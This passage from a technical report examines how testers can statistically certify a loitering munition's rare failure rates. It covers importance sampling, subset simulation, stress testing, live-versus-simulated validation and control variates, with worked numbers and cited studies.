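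A poor choice of sampling frequencies can make the estimate worse than plain sampling would. If testers rarely sample a condition that is fairly common in real use, each run under that condition carries a very large weight, and one failure can raise the estimate several times over. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the sampler produces more failures.

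One remedy is a defensive mixture. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their runs from the dangerous conditions and the rest from the ordinary profile. This keeps each run's weight at or below 1/(1 − α), which is 2 when half the runs are ordinary.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, reaches rare failures in stages. It requires a score that shows how close each run came to failing. For the munition, this could be how confidently its software classified an ambulance as a tank. Testers set a series of rising thresholds on the score, the last of which is failure itself. If F₁ is the event that a run passes the lowest threshold and F₆ is failure, then:

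P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅)

Each factor is the chance that a run that has crossed one threshold also crosses the next. The factors are much larger than their product, so testers can estimate each from a modest number of runs.

Testers begin with 1,000 random engagements and set the first threshold so that the 100 most dangerous exceed it. They make small changes to those 100, such as a slightly lower sun or a different angle of approach, and keep only changes that leave the danger score above the threshold, until they have 1,000 runs again. They then raise the threshold so that 100 of these exceed it, and repeat the process. If the sixth threshold is failure itself, the estimated probability of failure is 1/10 to the sixth power, or one in a million.

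With 1,000 independent runs, the relative error at each level is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. The squared errors add, so the relative error over six levels is √(6 × 0.009), or about 23%. Subset simulation reaches this accuracy with roughly 6,000 runs, while plain sampling would need about 18.5 million. *SCARCE* (2026) reports that the computation needed is proportional to the logarithm of 1/P for subset simulation, where P is the failure probability, and to 1/P itself for plain sampling. A failure ten times rarer therefore adds one more level of 1,000 runs to subset simulation but multiplies the runs needed for plain sampling by ten.

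In practice, the runs are not independent, because about ten of them descend from each survivor and resemble it. In the worst case, the descendants are near copies, and 1,000 runs at the later levels provide no more information than 100 independent ones. The overall error would then be about 68%.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

Searching for failures is different from estimating how often they occur, although both can use the same simulator. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish between finding any failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

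Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures. A second learned program controls the disturbances in the simulation, such as errors in the position of a nearby vehicle. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for using improbable disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using the method to search for likely near misses in prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reporting the results to the developers.

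Warner and colleagues used the technique on the truck that had completed 2,000 plain runs without a collision. After 1,000 training runs, the stress-testing program caused a collision in about 95% of the next 300. The program was choosing sensor errors in order to crash the truck, so this figure is not the truck's collision rate. The researchers also assumed an upper limit for the sensor errors rather than measuring the errors of the truck's real sensors.

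Nearly all the collisions also followed one pattern, which a developer could fix without learning about any other. A different search method, which trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far, caused only nine collisions in 300 runs (3%), but these were more varied and came from much more plausible sensor errors. In four of the nine, the truck could not have stopped in time however it braked.

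For a developer, a search can be more useful than an estimate, since a fault found in simulation costs little to fix. Searches may also suit software that changes often. Sitorus and colleagues trained a program to steer several ships into the path of a simulated vessel, and report that the program could be adapted to another version of the vessel's collision-avoidance system. The developer of a munition that is retrained every few months might reuse a search program similarly. But an official cannot count a search that finds no failures as a number of clean runs, because the search did not draw its runs from the operational profile, and a poor search can find nothing even when failures exist.

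### How large the savings have been

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues published one of the clearest early comparisons of these methods in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020). Their own method resembles splitting but replaces the hard thresholds with gradual ones, and uses a neural network to help the samples move between levels. They gave each method the same number of simulated runs, generally 50,000 to 100,000, and repeated every estimate ten times. The table shows the mean squared relative error, where 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%.

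| System | True failure rate | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling | Plain error ÷ neural bridge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, first design | 1 in 43,000 | 1.10 | 0.033 | 0.010 | 108 |
| Rocket landing, second design | 1 in 4,200 | 0.087 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 11 |
| Car climbing a hill | 1 in 62,000 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.095 | 2.6 |
| Racing car, first program | About 1 in 40,000 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 | 4.8 |
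| Racing car, second program | About 1 in 105,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 7.8 |

The squared error of plain sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so the last column shows roughly how many times as many runs plain sampling would need for the same accuracy. That factor reached about 100 for the rockets, which used conventional control software, and was between 3 and 8 for the cars, which were controlled by neural networks. Ordinary splitting barely helped with the racing cars and did worse than plain sampling on the hill. The racing programs, which steer from images, are the closest of these systems to the munition. On this evidence, a programme should not plan on a thousandfold reduction in runs for learned software without measuring it.

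Feng and colleagues followed in 2023 with dense reinforcement learning, a way of training simulated traffic to test self-driving cars. Almost all driving data contain no danger, so a program learning to create dangerous situations gets very little useful information from them. The method dealt with this problem, which He and colleagues call the curse of rarity.

More recent work has concentrated on guarantees. The errors given so far are typical errors, and an official may want a limit that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. Dietrich and colleagues provide one for importance sampling:

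upper limit = estimate + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. The test case was a simulated quadrotor drone that had to stay within a band of heights and failed in about 1.37% of runs. After a million runs, the weighted method gave an upper limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling. This is an improvement, but a failure that occurs in about 1 in 73 runs is not rare.

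Guaranteeing that a failure is rare can take many runs. In the munition example, 100,000 runs with half in haze at dusk gave a good estimate of 1 in 50,000, but at 95% confidence the formula gives an upper limit of about 1 in 5,000, twice what the requirement allows. Plain sampling with the same number of runs would typically produce two attacks, and the standard calculation for two failures gives an upper limit of about 1 in 16,000. The weighted method gives a weaker guarantee despite its better estimate because its formula allows for failures that the 50,000 runs outside the haze might have missed.

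Another way to reduce the number of runs is to prove part of the claim and simulate only the rest. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *ScenicProver* for a car's emergency braking and for a drone flying along a wall. They assumed that the makers of some of the sensors guaranteed the sensors' accuracy in certain conditions, such as clear air. With a few other assumptions, they could then prove that the whole system was safe in those conditions and use all the simulated runs for the remaining ones.

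| System | Conditions covered by proof | Guaranteed success, simulation alone | Guaranteed success, proof and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Drone | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

Both columns of results are for eight hours of simulation. The combined method cut the drone's possible failure rate from 0.39% to 0.19%, but that is still 19 times the munition's limit on attacks against forbidden objects. The method's benefit also depends on components with guarantees. In the braking example, a learned camera system had none, but the software took the middle of three distance readings, so two good sensors could override it. The munition relies only on its learned camera software to tell an ambulance from a tank.

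### Missed failure regions

Failures often fall into separate regions, such as haze at dusk and low sun on wet roads. A sampler that finds one region may concentrate on it and never visit another. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) warns that standard methods can then dangerously underestimate the probability of failure without any diagnostic check revealing the error. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), describes the failures by their "dominating points", the most likely failures in each part of the dangerous set. A sampler has to cover all of these points to guard against such underestimates.

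Kanjilal and Bect use a small mathematical problem to show how large the error can be. The true failure probability is about 1 in 31,000, and about 99% of the failures fall in one of two failure regions. At first the score worsens faster towards the minor region, so the survivors of each level cluster in that direction and the major region is lost. The minor region alone has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million, so a test that misses the major region gives a failure rate more than 100 times too low.

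They repeated the test 10,000 times, with about 4,500 runs in each repetition. Standard splitting grossly underestimated the probability in most repetitions, but the average was almost exactly right because a few estimates were far too high. A programme makes its estimate only once or a few times, so it would probably get a figure that is far too low. Plain sampling with 4,500 runs would usually have found no failures, and testers would have drawn the much weaker but true conclusion that the rate was below about 1 in 1,500.

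Kanjilal and Bect's method divides the conditions into several directions and keeps some samples in each. The method reduced the typical error from a factor of about 80 to about 3. But when they divided the conditions badly, it did no better than the standard method.

The same thing can happen to the munition. Suppose it also attacks a forbidden object once in 100,000 engagements outside the haze. There is a 61% chance that no such attack occurs in the 50,000 runs there. If none does, testers would report a rate of 1 in 50,000, with a stated error of about 10%, when the true rate is 1 in 33,000. The munition should still pass, but only because the missed failures happened to be infrequent.

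Testers can reduce the risk of missing an unknown failure region by keeping enough ordinary runs in the mixture. To have a 95% chance of hitting a region whose failures have a total probability of p, they need about 3/p ordinary runs, as many as in a zero-failure test. Rare-event methods can therefore measure known kinds of failure with far fewer runs than plain sampling, but they need at least as many to rule out unknown kinds. A claim that 6,000 runs can replace 18.5 million depends on the sampler having reached every important region, and an official should ask for evidence that it has. Repeating the estimate with a different score and different starting points would be a good first check.

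### Frequencies in war and slow software

All these methods require knowing how often each condition occurs in real use, which civil aviation can measure. Katz and colleagues describe how engineers built the encounter models for ACAS X from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. The models include links between variables, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes. ACAS X is now an accepted international standard, which shows that regulators will rely heavily on simulated rates when the frequencies come from good data. They also relied on real flights, as the developers flew 279 scripted encounters and tested the system in normal operations for nine months.

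An army has no such record for a future war. Sinha and colleagues assume that the frequencies are known and acknowledge that errors in them could lead to overconfidence. But testers can easily see how much the frequencies matter by changing the weights on existing runs, without simulating anything again. In the munition example, where all the failures occur in haze at dusk, reweighting the same 100,000 runs shows that the munition meets its limit only if haze at dusk makes up no more than 5% of engagements. An official could make that a condition of use, or forbid launches in haze at dusk, without predicting the weather of a future campaign.

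This works less well for anything the enemy controls. He and colleagues separate natural variables, such as weather, from adversarial ones, which respond to the system itself, and suggest assuming a reasonable worst case for the adversarial ones. If the enemy can choose to move at dusk in haze, the munition's relevant failure rate is 1 in 500, which is too high to pass.

The case for rare-event methods is strongest for software that has to run in real time. If each engagement takes ten minutes, 18.5 million plain runs would occupy 100 computers for three and a half years, whereas six levels of 1,000 runs would take about ten hours on the same machines. Testers are also most tempted to trust a small number of runs for this software, because the millions of plain runs that would reveal a missed region of failures would take too long. A programme could test its sampler on a less strict failure,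 such as aiming at a forbidden object without attacking it, which is common enough for plain sampling to check. A correct estimate would be encouraging, but the rarer failure might also occur under different conditions that the sampler misses.

### Conditions that nobody included

A sampler can reach only the conditions that its simulator contains. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) argues that even a perfectly accurate simulation leaves open which events to simulate. Simulation can spare developers from waiting on the road for a rare event they already know about, but they still need to watch as many miles of real traffic as before to discover which rare events matter. The paper also warns against fixing faults and repeating the same simulations until the software passes, because the software is then free only of the faults that those simulations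 can detect.

Other researchers had proved that the hill-climbing car's neural network would perform well from every starting position in a given range, provided the car began at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a very small initial speed, which the proof did not cover, and it failed about once in 62,000 attempts.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the munition's engagements involves something missing from the simulator, such as an ambulance under a camouflage net, and that the munition always attacks it. The true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit, and neither more simulated runs nor a different way of sampling them would reveal these failures.

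The best reply is that a limited guarantee still has value. DNV, a Norwegian certification company, took part in Dietrich and colleagues' work. Its *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* accepts that any simulated limit depends on the accuracy of the simulator and on the assumed frequencies. It argues that such evidence is useful when the assumptions are explicit, because others can then examine and challenge them. For example, if the munition is said to attack forbidden objects less than once in 10,000 engagements under a published list of conditions, reviewers can look for conditions missing from the list. Live testing can miss conditions too, since 100 live runs would probably not include a camouflaged ambulance either.

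The reply justifies using the estimate but does not remove the objection. An official still needs some idea of how often the munition will meet conditions outside the list. Koopman, Kane and Black point to an affordable way to find out, by collecting the observations with an ordinary vehicle instead of an autonomous one. By the zero-failure formula, about 30,000 independent observations without a surprise would show, with 95% confidence, that unlisted conditions arise less than once in 10,000 times. Without anyone firing a munition, reconnaissance aircraft could record vehicles, roads and weather over the kinds of terrain where the army expects to fight, and analysts could check each scene against the list. Peacetime flights would cover civilian traffic and weather fairly well, but not what the enemy will do to deceive the camera once the weapon is in use.

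## What live runs can show about a simulation's errors

A simulator can include every important condition at the right frequency and still mispredict what the munition does in those conditions. Testers can look for such errors by repeating live runs in the simulator. They fly the real munition, record the light, the weather and the position of every vehicle, rebuild that scene in the simulator, and run the same version of the software through it. They then compare each live run with its simulated copy.

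The two results in a pair can disagree in either direction. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests of driving systems. They explain that a simulator more benign than reality creates false confidence because it misses real failures. A simulator can also waste engineers' time with false alarms, which are failures that do not happen in reality. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in a paper on scenario testing, accept that false alarms may be tolerable but call missed hazards catastrophic. Here, a pair contains a missed failure if the live munition fails and the simulated one does not.

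### The limit on what pairs can prove

A live failure either appears in the simulated copy as well or is a missed failure:

P(live failure) = P(both fail) + P(missed failure)

The chance that both fail cannot be larger than the chance of a simulated failure, which gives an upper limit:

P(live failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(missed failure)

Testers can use simulated runs to measure the chance of a simulated failure very precisely. But they can measure how often the simulator misses real failures only with pairs, each consisting of a simulated run and a live run of the same scenario. If they draw m pairs independently from the operational profile and find no missed failure, they can use the zero-failure formula to conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of a missed failure per pair is below about 3/m.

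The munition's limit on attacks against forbidden objects is 1 in 10,000. If 100 pairs and 10 million simulated runs are all clean, the simulated failure probability is below about 1 in 3 million, but the chance of a missed failure is only known to be below 2.95%. The sum of these two bounds is about 3%, almost 300 times the limit, and another billion simulated runs would leave it at about 3%.

If the munition attacked nothing forbidden in the 100 live runs, those runs alone give the same 2.95%, so the 10 million simulated runs add nothing to the guarantee.

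No formula can improve on this without an assumption about the simulator. Imagine a munition that attacks forbidden objects in 2.9% of live engagements because of lens glare, which the simulator leaves out. It would complete 100 live runs without a failure about 5% of the time, and it would never fail in simulation. In those 5% of cases, its test record would be identical to that of a perfect munition, so no calculation from the record alone could tell them apart.

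Live runs can easily miss a serious error in a simulator. The simulator with clean, well-lit ambulances understated the real failure rate of 1 in 2,000 by a factor of ten, yet a series of 100 pairs would have a 95% chance of containing no failure that the simulator missed. Testers would need at least 6,000 pairs, at a cost of $1.2 billion, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one.

Pairs of live and simulated runs can validate a simulator only if nobody has used them to adjust it. Testers also need new pairs after retraining, because the new software may react to some detail of the simulated images that the old version ignored.

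Comparing a live run with its simulated rebuild also tests only part of the simulator. He and colleagues treat the model of the system and the model of its surroundings as separate estimates, either of which can be wrong. The comparison shows whether the simulated munition behaves realistically in that scene, but not whether the simulator generates such scenes as often as they occur in reality.

### Published versions of the limit

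Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give a closely related result. Their basic guarantee assumes that the simulator represents the real robot exactly. They then relax this assumption by adding an allowance, α, for the most by which the real failure probability may exceed the simulated one:

upper limit on real failure = upper limit from simulation + α

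The user has to supply α, and the three researchers acknowledge that choosing it "may be challenging". They checked the formula on a simulated walking robot by changing the random variation in its starting position, and the limit held whenever the true gap was no larger than α. This confirms the mathematics but does not help a tester justify an α of 1 in 10,000 for a real weapon, which would take about 30,000 live runs if the tester relied on clean pairs alone.

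The allowance α is also looser than a limit on missed failures, because false alarms can offset the misses. Suppose the real munition attacks ambulances only in haze and the simulated one attacks them only in rain, each in 1 of every 10,000 engagements. The two failure rates match, so α could be zero even though the simulator is wrong about every failure. If the army then moved to a hazier region, the real rate would rise but the simulated rate would not. Pairs of live and simulated runs can reveal this kind of error, which a comparison of overall rates would miss.

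Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, likewise compare individual runs. They point out that two systems can have identical overall distributions of results and still behave very differently when given the same input. By their definition, two systems conform if their behaviour differs by no more than a distance ε in all but a fraction δ of runs:

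P(distance between the two runs ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

If two systems conform and one meets a specification, the other meets nearly the same one. For the munition, the distance could be the largest gap between the live and simulated flight paths. If that gap never exceeded 20 metres in 100 pairs, testers could require the simulated munition to stay at least 20 metres further from an ambulance than the real one must. Measuring the gap uses more information from each pair than recording a pass or fail. But 100 pairs would still leave δ at about 3%, and in that 3% of engagements the real munition could stray any distance from its simulated path.

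A safety margin in the simulator can shorten live testing. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) subtracts the gap between simulation and reality from the margin that learned control software keeps in simulation. The smaller the remainder, the higher the paper's bound on the data needed to certify the software. Unsafe software cannot pass, however much data testers collect. Limits that cover every state of a system, such as those in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), need further constants as well as dense sampling.

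### Aiming live runs at simulated dangers

Testers can get more from their live runs by using the simulator to choose the conditions. Suppose it flags 1 engagement in 1,000 as dangerous, mostly in haze at dusk, and the munition behaves perfectly in the rest. The testers divide the limit of 1 in 10,000 equally between the flagged and unflagged conditions, and want 95% confidence in each half.

| Conditions | Share of engagements | Live failure rate to rule out | Clean live runs needed | Cost |
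|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as dangerous | 0.1% | 5% | 59 | $12 million |
| Not flagged | 99.9% | About 1 in 20,000 | About 59,900 | $12 billion |

The flagged conditions are rare in use, so the munition can fail up to 5% of the time in them without breaking the limit, and testing them takes only 59 runs. These runs also test the simulator's warnings. If the real munition turns towards ambulances in haze at dusk, as the simulated one did, developers have a real fault to fix. If it never does, the warning was probably false or exaggerated.

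Live checks are worthwhile because some simulated failures often do not occur on the real system. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which only some of the simulated failures also occurred on the physical vehicle, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system.

Live runs aimed at the conditions a simulator flags reveal almost nothing about the conditions it doesn't flag, which is where any missed failures would be. An official could save the $12 million by forbidding launches in haze at dusk, but the $12 billion problem would remain. Confirming every one of the simulator's warnings would not solve it either, because a simulator can model haze correctly and still omit glare.

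For the price of 100 live runs, testers could make 4,000 surrogate flights with the munition's camera and software. If the flights are independent and contain no failure that the simulation missed, the upper limit on the rate of such failures falls from 2.95% with 100 live runs to about 0.075%, which is still 7.5 times the required 0.01%.

### Average accuracy

Pairs are much more useful for common outcomes, such as hits on valid targets. Defence testers have good reason to want a way to combine live and simulated results on these. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom worked at DOT&E, note that contractors, developmental testers and operational testers work at different levels of realism, and that programmes struggle to combine their results.

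Statistics offers an old method for this, called control variates. Suppose the munition hits its target in 82 of 100 live runs. In simulated copies of the same 100 engagements it hits 84% of the time, but over a million simulated engagements drawn from the whole operational profile it hits only 80%. The 100 live engagements were apparently easier than average, so testers should adjust the live result downwards:

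corrected hit rate = live rate − β × (simulated rate in the paired engagements − simulated rate over the whole profile)

The factor β depends on how well the simulated results predict the live ones. With β at 0.9, the corrected hit rate is 82 − 0.9 × 4, or 78.4%. This better estimate falls slightly short of the munition's 80% requirement, which the uncorrected 82% appeared to meet.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive how much this reduces the statistical variance of the estimate. Let n be the number of pairs, k the number of additional simulated runs, and ρ the correlation between live and simulated results, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. With the best choice of β:

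variance with simulation = variance from live runs alone × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n))

When the number of simulated runs, k, is much larger than the number of live runs, n, the factor approaches 1 − ρ², and further simulated runs barely help. How much each live run helps then depends on the correlation, ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Variance that remains | Live-only runs that one paired run can replace |
|---|---|---|
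| 0.3 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 50 |

A good simulator can pay for itself when a programme wants a precise estimate of the hit rate. At a correlation of 0.9, the 100 pairs give as precise an estimate as about 526 live-only runs, so the simulator replaces 426 live runs, well above its break-even point of 300. At a correlation of 0.5, it replaces only 33, worth less than $7 million. With 100 pairs, it breaks even at a correlation of about 0.87.

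Simulated results can predict live ones only to the extent that some engagements are harder than others and the simulator reproduces those differences. If every engagement had the same 80% chance of a hit, and the outcomes of a live run and its simulated copy were independent, the correlation between live and simulated results would be zero even for a perfect simulator. In 16% of pairs, the live munition would miss while the simulated one hit.

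### Experiments with imperfect simulators

Luo and colleagues tested control variates on a self-driving car, measuring its distance to the nearest vehicle and its deviation from the middle of the lane. At intersections, they had 138 pairs of live and simulated runs and 781 additional simulated runs. For the distance measure, the correlation between live and simulated results was 0.995, and live driving alone would have needed 807 runs to match the precision achieved with the 138 pairs. The correlation was probably so high partly because the simulator rebuilt scenes from real driving logs. A similar correlation is less likely in a munition programme that has to model unfamiliar terrain.

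The results for a four-legged robot were much worse. Luo and colleagues measured how closely it followed speed commands in 200 live runs and their simulated copies, and found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two. The simulator reduced the variance by less than 1%, although the robot's software had learned to walk in simulation. They then used 50 of the pairs to train a correction that predicted the live result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, and by their formula 145 pairs would then match 200 live-only runs. Including the 50 pairs used to train the correction, the total is 195, a saving of only five live runs.

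A related method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the simulated average by adding the average difference between live and simulated results in the pairs. In the munition example, that gives 80% + (82% − 84%), or 78%. Statisticians developed it for cases where people can label a few examples reliably and a computer model can label many more with some errors.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They copied the real workspace in a physics simulator, built 3D models of about 120 real objects from photographs, and added as many as about 2,100 other simulated objects. To reduce the effect of chance, they used the same random seed in both halves of each pair and averaged the simulated result over 20 slightly different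 starting positions. Each estimate used 60 pairs.

| Experiment | Pairs | Correlation | Saving in live runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at intersections, distance to nearest vehicle (Luo and colleagues) | 138 | 0.995 | 83% |
| Arm trained on one task (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| Arm with a general-purpose model, four starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
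| The same arm and model, three easier starting positions (Badithela and colleagues) | 60 | About −0.05 | None |
| Four-legged robot, uncorrected (Luo and colleagues) | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |

The variance formula implies savings of about 48% and 34% for the arm at correlations of 0.72 and 0.59. The actual savings were smaller, partly because Badithela and colleagues wanted confidence intervals that are valid for small samples, and such intervals are wider. They also applied the full correction, in effect setting β to 1. If live and simulated results vary equally, this helps only when the correlation is above 0.5.

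With the general-purpose model, the main method's intervals stopped narrowing within the first 5,000 of up to 50,000 additional simulated runs. The remaining width came from estimating the difference between live and simulated results from only 60 pairs. The same obstacle underlies the 3/m limit, but it matters less here because an estimate of an average success rate is still useful with some uncertainty.

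An official should also ask how a programme calculated its intervals. Badithela and colleagues compared control variates with prediction-powered inference by treating one simulator as reality and another, with different lighting, as the simulation. Intervals from control variates could contain the true value less often than stated, and this could get worse as testers added simulated runs. Control variates rely on an estimate of the remaining variance from the pairs, which can be too low when there are few pairs. Prediction-powered inference, as they applied it, avoids this problem.

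Some high correlations in the literature compare average success rates rather than individual runs. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a learned simulator that generates video of what a robot will do. Six robot control programs each went through the same 90 sessions, and a language model judged success from the generated videos. The programs' average success rates in simulation had a correlation of 0.983 with their real averages. This is good evidence that the simulator can rank programs, but the figure cannot be used in the variance formula, because a simulator can get every average right and still predict individual runs badly.

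### Tests of agreement

Many programmes use a simpler check. They compare the failure rates from live and simulated tests and accept the simulator if the two are close. Zhao and colleagues formalise this check by passing a simulator if its estimated failure rate is within a tolerance of the live estimate, with a stated confidence. They divide the difference between the two estimates into chance variation in the simulated runs, chance variation in the live runs, and the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator reduces.

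The illustration uses invented figures for near misses by a self-driving car. In 500 road scenarios the car has 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%. The tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

| Simulator | Simulated runs | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the gap is within two points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,000 | 45 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original, more runs | 4,000 | 102 | 2.55% | 91% |
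| Improved | 2,000 | 58 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes the test, and 50,000 further runs then give a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The 500 road scenarios on their own are compatible with any real rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%, and the test allowed a gap of two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that testers who scale up the simulation still need evidence that it matches real operation beyond the limited sample.

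The test becomes very weak when failures are rare. In the munition's 100 live runs and their simulated copies, there would probably be no attacks on forbidden objects, so the two rates would agree perfectly, even if the real rate were five times the limit. A tolerance of two percentage points is 200 times the limit, and a tolerance small enough to be useful would require tens of thousands of live runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that their test may "certify" an inaccurate simulator in this situation. They consider a failed test more informative than a passed one, because failure is good evidence that either the simulator is inaccurate or the live sample is unrepresentative.

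A programme also cannot rely on how realistic its simulator looks. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, most often by making traffic, scenes or sensor data more realistic. Only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as the accuracy of the images together with the behaviour of the driving software. They conclude that reducing the discrepancy in one part of a simulator does not show that simulated and real tests would give the same result. A munition programme that makes its simulated haze more realistic still has to check whether the munition attacks the same vehicles in simulation and in live runs.

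### Correlation and rare failures

To use control variates for attacks on forbidden objects as well, testers would have to know the correlation between live and simulated results for those attacks. They cannot measure it from 100 live runs without a failure, because the formula for correlation divides by the variation in the live results, which would be zero.

One live failure would hardly help testers estimate the correlation between live and simulated failures, because the whole estimate would depend on that engagement. Suppose testers complete 10,000 pairs of live and simulated runs, and the live munition attacks an ambulance in one of them. If the simulated munition also attacks one in that pair and in no other, the measured correlation is 1. If it attacks one in a different pair instead, the measured correlation is about zero.

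When live and simulated failures are equally rare, the correlation between live and simulated outcomes is almost exactly the share of live failures that also occur in the simulated copies. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the number of live failures, not the number of live runs. If the true correlation is 0.9, testers need 36 live failures to measure it with a standard error of 0.05. At 1 failure in 10,000 runs, that takes about 360,000 live runs and costs $72 billion. Testing the requirement directly, with no failures allowed, takes a twelfth as many runs.

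Even a known correlation of 0.9 between simulated and live results would not be enough, because it would reduce the live runs needed only to about a fifth, which is still about 6,000 runs costing more than $1 billion. For the clean ambulances, the correlation could not be higher than about 0.32, because the real munition fails ten times as often as the simulated one. The number of live runs needed would then fall by at most about a tenth.

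Testers also cannot assume that a correlation measured on common outcomes holds for rare ones. A simulator might predict hits on tanks very well, because range and speed decide most of them, but be useless for ambulances, where the colour of the light matters more. For the robot arm, for example, the correlation was 0.59 across four starting positions, largely because one position was difficult in both the simulator and reality. When Badithela and colleagues removed that position, the arm succeeded more often and the correlation fell to about zero. The simulator had reproduced the large difference between easy and hard positions but not the smaller differences that decided the remaining failures.

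Luo and colleagues say their method concerns average performance and may miss safety problems that arise only in some conditions. They suggest extending it to measures of the worst outcomes.

Testers can still learn something about rare attacks from a quantity that varies in every run, such as how confidently the munition's software classifies an ambulance as a tank. If the munition attacks at 90% confidence and the scores in 100 live runs range from 2% to 40%, testers can simulate the same runs and check whether the simulated scores follow the live ones across that range. Poor agreement would expose an error in the simulator before the munition attacked anything, while good agreement would be a reason to trust the simulator more. But none of the live scores came near 90%, so testers would have to assume that the agreement continues up to that threshold.

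## When a simulation can be trusted beyond its live data

If simulated scores follow live ones up to 40%, testers may trust the simulator at 90%, where they have no live runs. This extrapolation assumes that the simulator stays accurate where nobody has checked it. Engineers extrapolate constantly, often with good reason. Someone who has measured how far a steel beam bends under one tonne can predict how far it will bend under two, but not under a load that makes it buckle.

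A programme can justify extrapolation by appealing to physical law, by validating the simulator piece by piece, or by arguing that its errors change only gradually between tested conditions.

### The Pentagon's rules

Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 tells testers to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation. The validation plan must describe how much of the weapon's operating range the live data will cover, and any condition that testers will not vary but that could significantly influence the results.

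Testers may sometimes use physical law "or other well-established sources of knowledge" to extend results to conditions not covered by the live data. They must then understand the model's limitations and quantify the uncertainty. If live data are scarce, they may also need to break the model into parts and validate each part and every connection between them. Otherwise they can vary the inputs, compare the model with more detailed ones, or ask experts to review it, but the manual leaves open whether they will learn anything from this. It warns that a lack of live data may prevent accreditation for those conditions.

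The ban on validating a model with the data used to build it is especially important here, because a model adjusted to match 100 flights at sea level will match those flights even if its predictions for mountain flights are wrong.

Validators must estimate the uncertainty even without live results for comparison, and the manual accepts rough estimates based on educated guesses. Such an estimate may be adequate for the munition's flight path, where engineers can say the error is a few metres, but a guess at how often the munition mistakes an ambulance for a tank could be wrong by a factor of 100.

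### Physical law

The lift on a wing follows a well-tested formula:

lift = ½ × air density × speed² × wing area × lift coefficient

At 3,000 metres the air is about 26% thinner than at sea level, so the loitering munition has to fly about 16% faster to get the same lift. A programme that has tested only at sea level can therefore predict the munition's minimum speed in the mountains. If engineers know the lift coefficient to within 3%, the prediction is accurate to about 1.5%.

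The prediction assumes that the formula still applies, that the coefficient is right for the new conditions, and that nothing important is missing. Errors rarely come from the formula. If ice forms on the wing, lift still depends on air density and speed in the same way, but the coefficient measured on a dry wing is now wrong.

Physical law also lets testers learn more from a few live runs. One flight at 3,000 metres can test the predicted 16% increase, and a measured increase of 25% would show that the model had left something out. Testers with few live runs should therefore do some of them in conditions far from those already tested.

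### Validating the parts and their connections

Suppose the munition's simulator has four parts, for the camera, the recognition software, the guidance and the airframe, with three connections between them. If the simulator can mispredict an engagement only when at least one of these seven pieces is wrong, then:

P(simulator wrong) ≤ sum of the seven probabilities that a piece is wrong

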